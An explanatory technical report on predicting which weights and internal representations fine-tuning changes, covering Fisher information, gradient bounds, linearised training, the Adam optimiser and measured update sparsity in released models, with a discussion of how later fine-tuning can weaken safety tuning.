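# Predicting which internal representations fine-tuning will change, and what this means for safety tuning

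## Fine-tuning, internal representations and what a prediction must say

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained model on a smaller, selected dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and their customers use it to adapt that assistant to their own work. Some of the model's internal quantities change a great deal during fine-tuning, while others hardly change. Researchers have proposed several measurements that might predict, before training begins, how much each will change. This matters for safety because developers also use fine-tuning to train models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken that behavior.

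### How a language model computes and learns

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block. Attention lets one position in the text gather information from others. For example, a model can use the word "river" to determine which kind of "bank" the text means (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a number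 called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes from each input. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something about the input. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a recognisable property, such as the text being in French.

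Training changes a model's weights through gradient steps. A loss measures how badly the model did on some examples, for instance how little probability it gave to the correct next token. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each step moves every weight a small amount in the direction opposite its gradient, and a setting called the learning rate scales the move. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, the simplest method subtracts 0.002 from the weight. Most language-model training uses a variant called Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes. Under Adam, a weight with consistently small gradients can change about as much as one with consistently large gradients, so a small gradient does not necessarily mean a small change.

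### The main kinds of post-training

Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training, and its methods differ mainly in where the text comes from and how its quality is judged.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses written by people or other models. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one while limiting how far the model drifts from a fixed reference copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a reward score for each. The score may come from a second model that imitates human rankings, or from a program that checks mathematical answers. Training then makes high-scoring responses more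 likely.

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model gives guidance at each point in it. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the student therefore gets guidance after its own mistakes, which an answer written by the teacher would not contain.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts all these methods by who produced the training text. On-policy training uses responses from the current model, and off-policy training uses text from elsewhere. This difference plausibly affects how much a model has to change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reason in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that a model needs little correction on text to which it already assigns high probability.

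LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, can be combined with any of these methods, since it concerns how a model stores the change. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product the model adds to W. This takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, and *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, concludes that most post-training falls within the range where LoRA can match full fine-tuning. LoRA makes it harder to count changed weights, because the original weights stay fixed while the sum that the model uses may differ from W in almost every entry.

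### Three meanings of "moving"

When people say fine-tuning "moved" part of a model, they can mean that a weight changed, that the activations on the same input changed, or that the output changed. People easily confuse these meanings, and a toy network shows why it is important to distinguish them.

In a simple example, a network has two inputs, x and z, and a single hidden unit. The unit computes w·x + v·z and replaces any negative result with zero. The network's output is the resulting activation times a third weight, a. The weights are w = 2, v = 1 and a = 3, and the inputs are x = 1 and z = 0.

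| Change to the weights | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| Double w and v, halve a | 4 | 6 |
| Raise a from 3 to 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Raise v from 1 to 7 | 2 | 6 |

Doubling w and v while halving a changes every weight and the activation, but leaves the output the same for every input. Raising a changes the output but not the activation. Raising v changes neither on the test input, but when z is set to 1, it raises the output from 9 to 27.

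Real networks allow many such compensating changes, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. For example, a network's outputs stay the same if one swaps two neurons together with their connections, adds the same amount to every logit before the softmax, or transforms two of the matrices inside an attention block in opposite ways. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that networks with one hidden layer can compute identical functions with almost unrelated activation patterns, and different functions with closely matching ones. Fine-tuning takes small steps from a fixed starting point, so it probably does not move the weights far along these symmetries. Still, a measured change in activations is not by itself evidence of a change in what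 the model does.

Fine-tuning can change the activations in layer 20 without changing that layer's weights, because changed weights in layer 3 alter the input that layer 20 receives. A correct map of changed weights and a correct map of changed activations may therefore highlight different layers of the same model.

Even the simplest meaning of "change", that a weight has a new value, depends on the numerical precision used to compare the values. Training often keeps the weights at high precision and runs the model on a copy rounded to bfloat16 format. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) give the example of a weight near 0.01, where rounding hides shifts of up to roughly 0.00004 and a typical step at their learning rate is about 0.000003. The rounded value may not change until the weight has moved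 a dozen or so steps in the same direction. In one run described in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), nearly every weight changed at full precision after an update, but more than 97 per cent looked unchanged in 16-bit form.

Update sparsity, the usual summary figure, is the share of parameters whose stored value is the same before and after training. It depends on the precision of the stored values and on the tolerance for treating two values as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues count two bfloat16 values as equal when they differ by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 10% and still count as unchanged.

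### Four candidate predictors

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) introduces the idea by comparing two weights nudged by the same amount, where the one with higher Fisher information shifts the probabilities more. The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to compute for a large model, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. In the toy network, changing either w or a alone alters the output, so the diagonal entries for both are nonzero, but they cannot show that changes to w and a together can cancel out.

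Versions of the score also differ in which answers they use. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) samples answers from the model itself, so its score needs prompts but no reward, teacher or example responses. The empirical Fisher instead takes gradients on given answers. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) computes it on a particular task's training set, so its score is specific to that task.

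Fisher-based rankings belong to a broader family of gradient-importance scores. These scores rank weights or neurons by using gradients to estimate how much changing them would change the loss or the output. A simple score is the size of the gradient on a sample of data. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) examines one that needs less computation because it reuses the record of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep.

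None of these scores shows by itself whether a weight will change a lot or a little during fine-tuning. A sensitive weight could move a lot, because changing it has a large effect, or it could stay about the same, because the model's existing abilities depend on it. Engineers use Fisher scores both to choose which weights to train and to choose which to protect from training. Anyone making a forecast therefore has to choose one interpretation before seeing the data.

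The other two candidates, token frequency and contextual diversity, are properties of words that can be computed without examining the model's internals. Token frequency is how often a token occurs in a body of text. One reason to expect it to matter is that a token's embedding receives a gradient through the input only when the token appears in the training examples. Contextual diversity is the number or variety of contexts in which a word occurs. "Francisco" may be fairly common in American news, but it mostly follows "San", whereas an equally frequent word such as "quickly" appears in almost any context. Because common words tend to occur in many contexts, the two properties are correlated, and researchers who measure only one may attribute the other's effect to it. Both are used to predict how far a word's representation will shift, whereas Fisher scores usually concern individual weights.

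### How to score a prediction

The most direct test measures the overlap between the weights predicted to change and those that changed most. Suppose a model has a million weights and a score selects the top 1 per cent, or 10,000. After training, these are compared with the 10,000 weights that changed most. A random selection would match about 100 of them, so 3,000 matches would be thirty times better than chance. The chance baseline depends heavily on the size of the set, and also on the formula. In one comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, training had updated 36.7 per cent of the weights, so a random selection of the same size would include, on average, 36.7 per cent of the updated weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) uses Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared items by the number of items on either list. On that scale, two random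 1 per cent selections score about 0.005 instead of 0.01.

Rank correlation compares the full predicted order with the full observed order, on a scale from −1 (exact reversal) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (perfect agreement). It suits cases with no natural cut-off, such as ranking layers or words. Its weakness is that it counts every item. If most weights barely move, their order is largely noise, and a prediction that correctly ranks the few weights that move most at the top can still correlate poorly with the observed order.

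A third approach is to intervene by freezing everything except the parts that the score selected, training the model, and measuring how much of the usual improvement remains. This tests whether the selected parts are *sufficient* for learning, not whether unrestricted training would have used them. The distinction matters because Adewuyi and colleagues report that training a random 1 per cent of the weights can match full training in reinforcement learning on small models. Success with a predicted set therefore means little unless it is compared with a random set of equal size. The random set also needs a suitable learning rate. Adewuyi and colleagues used a rate a hundred times higher for their 1 per cent selections than for full training, and a control left at the ordinary rate could fail for that reason alone.

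All three tests mislead if the score was computed from the outcome it is meant to predict. Mukherjee and colleagues compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, note which weights changed, then return to the starting point and train only those. The experiment provides evidence about how training works, but it cannot forecast that run, since finding the weights required finishing the run. Zhang and colleagues instead compute Fisher scores on the initial model and fix their selection before the first training step. Scores from the optimiser's records are an intermediate case, because they exist only once training is under way. A list of changed weights from one completed run can also serve as a forecast if it is tested on a new run with different data or a different random seed.

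The choice of outcome also matters. A score that identifies the largest gradients at one point in training may still miss the largest changes at the end of training, because noise, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule also affect those changes. Zhang and colleagues limit their theoretical claim to the gradients for this reason.

### Safety tuning as a change that others can change again

Safety tuning is post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) treat refusal as one of the main objectives of post-training and study it inside the network as well as in the output. They compare activations on harmful and harmless requests to extract a "refusal direction", the direction in activation space along which the two groups separate. Comparing this direction before and after post-training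 shows whether the internal representation changed, which counting refusals cannot show.

The usual output measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. If the rate rises from 2 to 30 per cent after further training, the model's behaviour has changed, but researchers cannot tell from the rate alone whether the training overwrote the weights that safety tuning had set, or left them in place and changed something downstream. The two cases could require different remedies.

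Safety tuning is a fine-tuning change to a pretrained model, with no special status in the network. It often takes little compute compared with pretraining. According to figures Türkoğlu cites for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, all its post-training took under 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Anyone who trains the model further, whether by downloading its weights or through a company's fine-tuning service, applies gradient steps to the same weights. This is true even of benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful content and is not intended to weaken the safety tuning. The toy weight v illustrates why this is a practical worry. If a change affects only how the model responds to harmful requests, a customer who tests the fine-tuned model only on ordinary requests would not see it.

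Whether a forecast could help depends on who makes it and when. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service has the customer's data and can compute any of these scores before training starts. A developer who publishes model weights can only guess what others will do with the model, so at release they cannot compute a score that requires the future training data.

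## Theory: what Fisher information and gradients imply about where training acts

A Fisher score is useful as a forecast only if it is connected to what training does. A theorem establishes part of this connection by showing that a weight's Fisher information limits how large a gradient it can receive. Getting from the first gradient to the finished model depends on approximations that hold well in some training runs and badly in others.

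### The Fisher matrix and its diagonal

Let θᵢ be one weight of a model, and let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. The basic quantity is the rate at which the log of that probability changes as the weight rises:

hᵢ(x, y) = ∂ log π(y | x) / ∂θᵢ

If hᵢ is 2 for a response, raising the weight by 0.01 makes that response about 2 per cent more likely. Statisticians call hᵢ the score, but we call it the log-gradient to avoid confusion with importance scores.

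In the Fisher information matrix F, the entry for weights i and j is the average of hᵢ × hⱼ over a set of prompts and over responses that the model itself generates. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, defines it as the covariance of the log-gradients, which is the same thing because log-gradients average to zero. The diagonal entry for a single weight is an average square, with E standing for the average:

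Fᵢ = E[hᵢ(x, y)²]

The matrix matters because it converts a change in weights into a change in behaviour. The usual measure of the latter is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the old and new probabilities of responses that the old model writes. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. For a small change d in the weights,

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

This holds because KL is zero at d = 0 and never negative, so it has no slope there. The first term in its expansion that can differ from zero is the second-order term, which depends on its curvature, and that curvature equals F. *Where to Adapt Matters* proves this for smooth probabilities and a set of possible outputs that does not change with the weights. Doubling a small change in the weights therefore roughly quadruples the shift in behaviour. With only the diagonal of F, the estimate becomes ½ ΣFᵢdᵢ², which has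 a separate term for each weight.

The diagonal of the Fisher matrix misses how changes to different weights can cancel, as the toy network from earlier shows. Its output is a(wx + vz), with w = 2, v = 1 and a = 3, and the input is x = 1, z = 0. If the output is the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, KL is half the squared change in output. The output rises by 3 per unit of w and by 2 per unit of a, so the diagonal entries for w and a are 9 and 4, and the off-diagonal entry is 6. If w rises by 0.02 and a falls by 0.03, the output barely changes, from 6 to 5.9994. The full matrix gives a KL of zero, which is nearly right, while the diagonal gives 0.0036, the KL for an output shift of about 0.085.

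The weight v has zero Fisher information here because z is zero, so v has no effect. On an input with z = 1, its Fisher information is 9. A weight's Fisher information is therefore defined only relative to a particular set of prompts.

The Fisher diagonal is very uneven in real models. Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024), in *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*, found that a tiny share of the weights in three older models, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, had very high Fisher scores. In BERT, disturbing the 0.25 per cent of weights with the highest scores distorted the loss around the trained model about as much as disturbing the top 40 per cent. But they used the empirical Fisher, which can behave quite differently from the true Fisher.

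### How the empirical Fisher depends on the answers

The empirical Fisher also averages squared gradients of the log-probability, but over the answers in a dataset. Suppose a model answers yes or no and has a single parameter that raises the logit of "yes". If the model gives "yes" probability p, the gradient is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no". Averaging the squares under the model's own probabilities gives a Fisher of p(1 − p). The empirical Fisher is (1 − p)² if the dataset's answers are all "yes", and p² if they are all "no".

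| Probability of "yes" | Fisher | Empirical, answers all "yes" | Empirical, answers all "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

The Fisher shrinks as the model becomes more confident in predicting "yes". The empirical Fisher shrinks much faster if the answers in the data are also "yes", and grows if they are "no". When the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and every answer is "yes", the empirical Fisher is 99 times smaller than the Fisher. The difference is even larger in regression. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared error, so it vanishes on data the model fits perfectly, while the true Fisher does not.

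The true and empirical Fisher agree when the model's probabilities match those of the process that produced the data and there is enough data. Kunstner and colleagues consider this unlikely for large networks, which can fit their training examples almost perfectly. They recommend the true Fisher as a measure of curvature, and point out that sampling one answer per prompt from the model gives an unbiased estimate of it with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. They rightly object that many authors call both quantities "the Fisher", since two results that seem to conflict may be based on different ones.

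For forecasting, though, a score's dependence on the answers is partly an advantage, because the goal is to predict where training on those particular answers will act. *Where to Adapt Matters*, for example, compares layers by computing the empirical Fisher on a new task's responses.

### Why low Fisher means a small gradient

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the gradient for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The proof uses a fact about probabilities and a standard inequality.

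The log-gradient hᵢ averages to zero over the model's own responses. Multiplying π by the derivative of log π gives the derivative of π, so the average of hᵢ is the derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its derivative is zero, and changing a weight cannot make every response more likely at once.

In reinforcement learning the objective is the average reward, Σπ(y | x) r(x, y). Differentiating it with respect to weight i gives

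gᵢ = E[r × hᵢ]

Since hᵢ averages to zero for each prompt, subtracting the prompt's mean reward r̄ changes nothing, and gᵢ = E[(r − r̄) × hᵢ].

In supervised fine-tuning the responses come from some other distribution ν, such as human writers. The gradient is the average of hᵢ over *their* responses. Weighting each response by ν/π turns this into an average over the model's responses, and subtracting 1 from the weight again changes nothing:

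gᵢ = E[(ν/π − 1) × hᵢ]

Both gradients are now averages of some signal a times hᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the root-mean-square of one factor times the root-mean-square of the other. The root-mean-square of hᵢ is √Fᵢ, so

|gᵢ| ≤ √E[a²] × √Fᵢ

The first factor, the signal scale, is the same for every weight. In reinforcement learning it is the square root of the average variance of the reward for a given prompt. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate q, it is √(q(1 − q)), which peaks at 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and falls to about 0.1 at 99 per cent success. If the model always succeeds or always fails, the signal scale is zero and no weight receives any expected gradient from the reward.

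In supervised fine-tuning, the signal scale measures how far the example responses depart from what the model would write. If the data contain one fixed response to which the model gives probability p, the signal scale is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 for p = 0.5 and about 10 for p = 0.01. Whole responses are far less probable. A 100-token response in which each token has probability 0.8 has a p of about 2 in 10 billion and a signal scale near 70,000. The theorem still holds, but a limit that high rules out almost nothing, so the theorem is informative mainly for on-policy training and much less so for examples the model didn't write.

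Using the empirical Fisher avoids this problem. The size of an average is never larger than the root-mean-square of the same values, so the size of the supervised gradient is at most the square root of the empirical Fisher on the training answers, with a signal scale of exactly 1. However, the score then describes only one dataset and has to be recomputed for each new one.

The bound runs in one direction only. A low Fisher forces a small expected gradient, but a high Fisher merely permits a large one.

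### Fisher as disagreement between likely tokens

Why should a weight have low Fisher at all? Zhang and colleagues answer with a formula for a single position in the text. Let jₐ be the rate at which the logit of token a rises with the weight. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the log-gradient of a token is its own jₐ minus the probability-weighted average of all of them. Squaring and averaging gives a variance:

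Fisher at one position = variance of jₐ under the model's own next-token probabilities

For a whole response, these variances add up across tokens. The cross terms between positions average to zero because each token's log-probability gradient has mean zero given the preceding tokens. A weight that raises every plausible token's logit equally does not affect the choice between them, so its Fisher information is zero.

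Suppose that after their prefix "She drank a cup of", the model gives "tea" probability 0.5, "coffee" 0.4 and "rock" 0.1. Parameter A raises only the logits of "tea" and "coffee", each by 1 per unit. Its average sensitivity is 0.9, and its variance across tokens is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Parameter B raises only the logit of "tea", at the same rate, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. B has higher Fisher information because it changes the relative probability of the two likely tokens, while A raises both of their logits equally.

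Suppose the reward is 1 for "tea" and 0 otherwise. The model succeeds half the time, so the signal scale is 0.5 and the bounds are 0.5 × √0.09 = 0.15 for A and 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25 for B. The table compares these bounds with the actual gradients and also covers two other training signals.

| Training signal | Signal scale | A: bound | A: gradient | B: bound | B: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
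| Reward for "tea" | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward for "tea" or "coffee" | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Supervised example "rock" | 3 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

B has the higher Fisher in all three rows, but A receives the larger gradient in the second and third, even though every gradient stays within its bound. A Fisher ranking is a good forecast only if such reversals are uncommon among real weights and tasks, which has to be tested empirically. The empirical Fisher ranks A and B correctly in the third row, at 0.81 and 0.25, because it is computed from the answer "rock".

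Zhang and colleagues propose that on-policy training keeps most Fisher values low because likely continuations must fit the same grammar and topic, so most weights affect them similarly. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they compared the average variance under the model's probabilities with the variance under a uniform choice from the vocabulary. The first was 16 per cent of the second before training and 4 per cent after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This fits their explanation, but the low variance could also arise simply because the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99, two draws will match about 98 per cent of the time, and the variance will be small however differently the weights affect the other tokens. The comparison changes both how concentrated the probabilities are and which tokens receive them, so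 it cannot separate the two effects.

### High Fisher as a reason to protect and a reason to expect change

The best-known use of Fisher information in continual learning seems to point the opposite way. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted a network to learn task B without losing task A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

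loss = loss on B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the weight's value after task A, Fᵢ is its Fisher information on task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly when its Fisher information is higher. In the Bayesian justification, Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate the range of plausible values for each weight, given task A's data, as a bell curve around θᵢ* that is narrower where the Fisher information is higher. Using this curve as the prior for learning task B produces the penalty.

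They tested the method on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels in a fixed way. Ordinary training on task B ruined performance on task A. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected task A better but left the network too little freedom to learn task B. Weighting the penalty by Fisher information let the network learn task B while retaining task A. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method reduces forgetting, though the network learned the new task slightly less well.

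High Fisher information on the *old* task marks a weight as one to protect, because moving it would disrupt behaviour on that task, as the KL formula shows. On the *new* task's prompts, Fisher information limits the gradient the weight can receive, so a high value means that training may move it. One value can't replace the other, because they are computed on different data. For example, the toy weight v has zero Fisher information when z = 0, so a new task made only of such inputs gives it no gradient, however much v matters to an old task in which z = 1.

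Suppose the two Fishers are equal and each gradient is as large as its Fisher allows. Under ordinary gradient steps, a weight with 100 times the Fisher of another gets a gradient ten times as large and moves ten times as far. With the springs added, it is also held 100 times as stiffly, so under a constant gradient from the new task it comes to rest after moving a tenth as far as the other weight. The Fisher values are the same in both cases, so the change in training method alone reverses the prediction.

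Fine-tuning damages old behaviour when it moves weights that the behaviour depends on. In one plain gradient step, the limit on how far a weight can move grows with the square root of its Fisher information on the new task. Ignoring interactions between weights, the damage from that movement is proportional to the weight's old-task Fisher times the square of the distance moved. The limit on the damage is therefore proportional to the product of the two Fishers. For safety tuning, the weights to worry about would be those with high Fisher on both harmful requests and the customer's prompts. How many there are depends on the tasks. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher matrices of two heavily shuffled digit tasks, they found little overlap in the early layers, but the layers near the output were still used for both tasks.

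Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, apply the same distinction to vision-language models. Common reinforcement learning methods penalise KL from an earlier model, but measure it on the current task's prompts. In their experiments this penalty failed to prevent forgetting and slowed new learning. They prove that the fall in average reward on an old task is at most

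B × √(H/2 × KL)

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum response length, and KL the average per token *on the old task*. With a reward between 0 and 1, responses of up to 200 tokens and an average KL of 0.0001, success on the old task can fall by at most 10 percentage points. The proof requires only a reward with a limited range, so a reward of 1 for refusing a harmful request would also qualify. Keeping KL small on a customer's ordinary prompts carries no such guarantee unless those prompts resemble the harmful ones.

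Luo and colleagues also link the two readings across successive tasks. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that a weight's expected squared movement during a task is proportional to its Fisher information on that task, times a factor that varies from weight to weight. They then take the weights that moved most during one task and hold them still during the next. A weight can move because it matters to the first task, and need protection afterwards for the same reason. This works even if the factor is uneven across weights, as long as it is large enough for a substantial share of the high-Fisher weights. The factor depends partly on how well the reward lines up with the log-gradient, and that alignment is what reversed the order of A and B above.

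### From changed weights to changed representations

All of this concerns weights and output probabilities. To get from there to representations, theorists often replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ₀ + d) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · d

Here f can be a logit or the activation of a single unit, and ∇f lists its rate of change with each weight. Suppose one training step d = η∇f(x′), with step size η, raises f on an example x′. The output on any other input x then changes by about η∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). The dot product is called the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how similarly the outputs on two inputs depend on the weights. An activation h changes by about η∇h(x) · ∇f(x′), so we can forecast changes in representations using only gradients at the starting weights.

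In the toy network, for example, one gradient step of size 0.01 to raise the output on x = 1, z = 0 moves w from 2 to 2.03 and a from 3 to 3.02, and leaves v at 1.

| Input (x, z) | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training example | 2 → 2.03 | 6 → 6.13 |
| (1, 1) | 3 → 3.03 | 9 → 9.15 |
| (0, 1) | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3.02 |

The last input shares nothing with the training example at the hidden unit, and its activation there does not change. Its output still changes because training changed a later weight. In the same way, fine-tuning could leave a model's representation of harmful requests intact but change how the model uses it.

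Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, prove the general version for a two-layer linear model. A matrix B turns the input into features, and an output layer, or head, combines them. Each example's gradient for B is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of that example's input. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, training never changes Bu, the features along u. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the altered features of the training data and then combines the unaltered features of other inputs incorrectly.

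Their experiments with image models agree with the direction of the theorem's prediction. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than training the head alone on familiar kinds of images (85.1 per cent against 82.9) but lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones (59.3 against 66.2). On one animal dataset, features moved by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. That is only 11 per cent less movement for the unfamiliar images, whereas the theorem contrasts change with no change. The unfamiliar images showed different kinds of the same animals, such as polar bears in place of black bears, so they were far from orthogonal to the training data.

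In a language model, the same algebra applies to each weight matrix at each training step, with the incoming activations as its inputs. But a fine-tuning set of a million tokens produces a million activation vectors in a space of perhaps a few thousand dimensions, so hardly any direction will be exactly untouched. Directions that the fine-tuning data barely activate should still change less than others. Distortion should also be milder in assistants, because they are normally fine-tuned with the output layer they already have. Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the distortion to starting with a random head, and features moved 10 to 100 times less when they trained the head first.

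There is some encouraging evidence that the straight-line approximation describes language models, but the question is still open. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On eight tasks, the approximation consistently recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel stayed roughly constant, which were their two criteria for success. Failures tended to occur with awkward prompts, such as a bare colon for a task on classifying questions. Their theoretical explanation is that when the prompt makes a task resemble pretraining, a large model can nearly do it already and needs only a small change.

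Half the improvement is a lenient standard, and post-training an assistant involves far more data than this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still cites this work as evidence that language-model fine-tuning is close to linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, however, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note that the approximation does not always hold. They enforce it by penalising distance from the starting weights. Their upper bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time without the penalty but levels off with it. Even with the penalty, their bound on the gap between the real and linearised outputs keeps growing, and too strong a penalty hurts task performance. The forecast is therefore most trustworthy for short fine-tuning runs that change the weights only slightly.

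### From one gradient to a finished run

The gradient bound applies to a single step, but the final change depends on how the steps add up. A gradient of 0.01 that always has the same sign moves a weight further over 1,000 steps than a gradient of 0.1 that keeps switching sign.

The bound also concerns the average gradient, while each real step uses a small batch and includes noise. Random steps partly cancel, but they still move a weight somewhat. With a 0-or-1 reward, no single response's reward can differ from the mean by more than 1, so the average squared gradient from one response is at most Fᵢ. Low-Fisher weights therefore have gradients with little noise as well as a small average, which limits how much noise can disturb the Fisher ranking. Supervised fine-tuning on improbable text has no comparable guarantee.

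A bigger problem is that Adam divides each step by recent gradient sizes. Kunstner and colleagues observe that this effectively cancels the gradient's magnitude, which is what the Fisher limits. In the example of the reward for "tea", the gradients for A and B were 0.05 and 0.25, so plain gradient steps move B five times as fast. With Adam and one response per batch, the divisors settle near 0.15 and 0.25, which are the bounds here, and B moves only three times as fast. With very large batches, the noise averages out, each divisor approaches the gradient it divides, and the two parameters move at the same speed. Under Adam, how consistently a gradient points one way matters more than how large it is, and the diagonal Fisher does not measure consistency.

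Adam also weakens the guarantee that some features stay unchanged. Early in training, its steps resemble the signs of the gradients, and Malladi and colleagues build a separate kernel for this case. If every training input is a multiple of (2, 1), plain gradient steps don't change features along the perpendicular direction (1, −2). Steps that use only the signs of the gradient's entries run along (1, 1), which is not perpendicular to (1, −2), so they do change those features.

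Finally, the Fisher information changes as the model does. Zhang and colleagues found that over 70 per cent of the highest-ranked weights stayed among the highest-ranked through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but how stable a ranking is depends on how far training moves the probabilities. If the tea-drinking model is fine-tuned on "rock" until its probabilities are 0.25 for "tea", 0.2 for "coffee" and 0.55 for "rock", A's Fisher information rises from 0.09 to about 0.25 and B's falls from 0.25 to about 0.19, so a ranking made before training has them in the wrong order.

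## Comparisons of released models: which weights changed

A gradient bound covers a single step, but anyone can measure the total change from training in an open model. Developers often publish the weights from before and after a stage of post-training, and subtracting one set from the other gives the change in every weight. This comparison helps predict which weights later runs will change only if those runs change the same ones.

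### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models from several families, counting a weight as unchanged if training moved it by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Nothing in these training methods was designed to keep weights fixed.

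The exact figures depend on the tolerance, as a stricter one of 0.00000001 shows.

| Model | Method | Unchanged, usual tolerance (%) | Unchanged, strict tolerance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Preference training (DPO) | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | Preference training (DPO) | 95.2 | 87.6 |
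| Eurus 7B | Preference training (KTO) | 96.0 | 71.8 |

The most striking figure falls from 96 to 72 per cent. The appendix also lists a preference-trained Mistral model at 53 per cent by the usual tolerance, which is below the headline range. All of these figures are still far above those for SFT.

The changes were spread about evenly over the layers and weight matrices, except that the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations between blocks, hardly changed. Rounding may explain this, because these weights usually start pretraining at 1, and a change of less than 0.002 to a bfloat16 value near 1 is lost to rounding.

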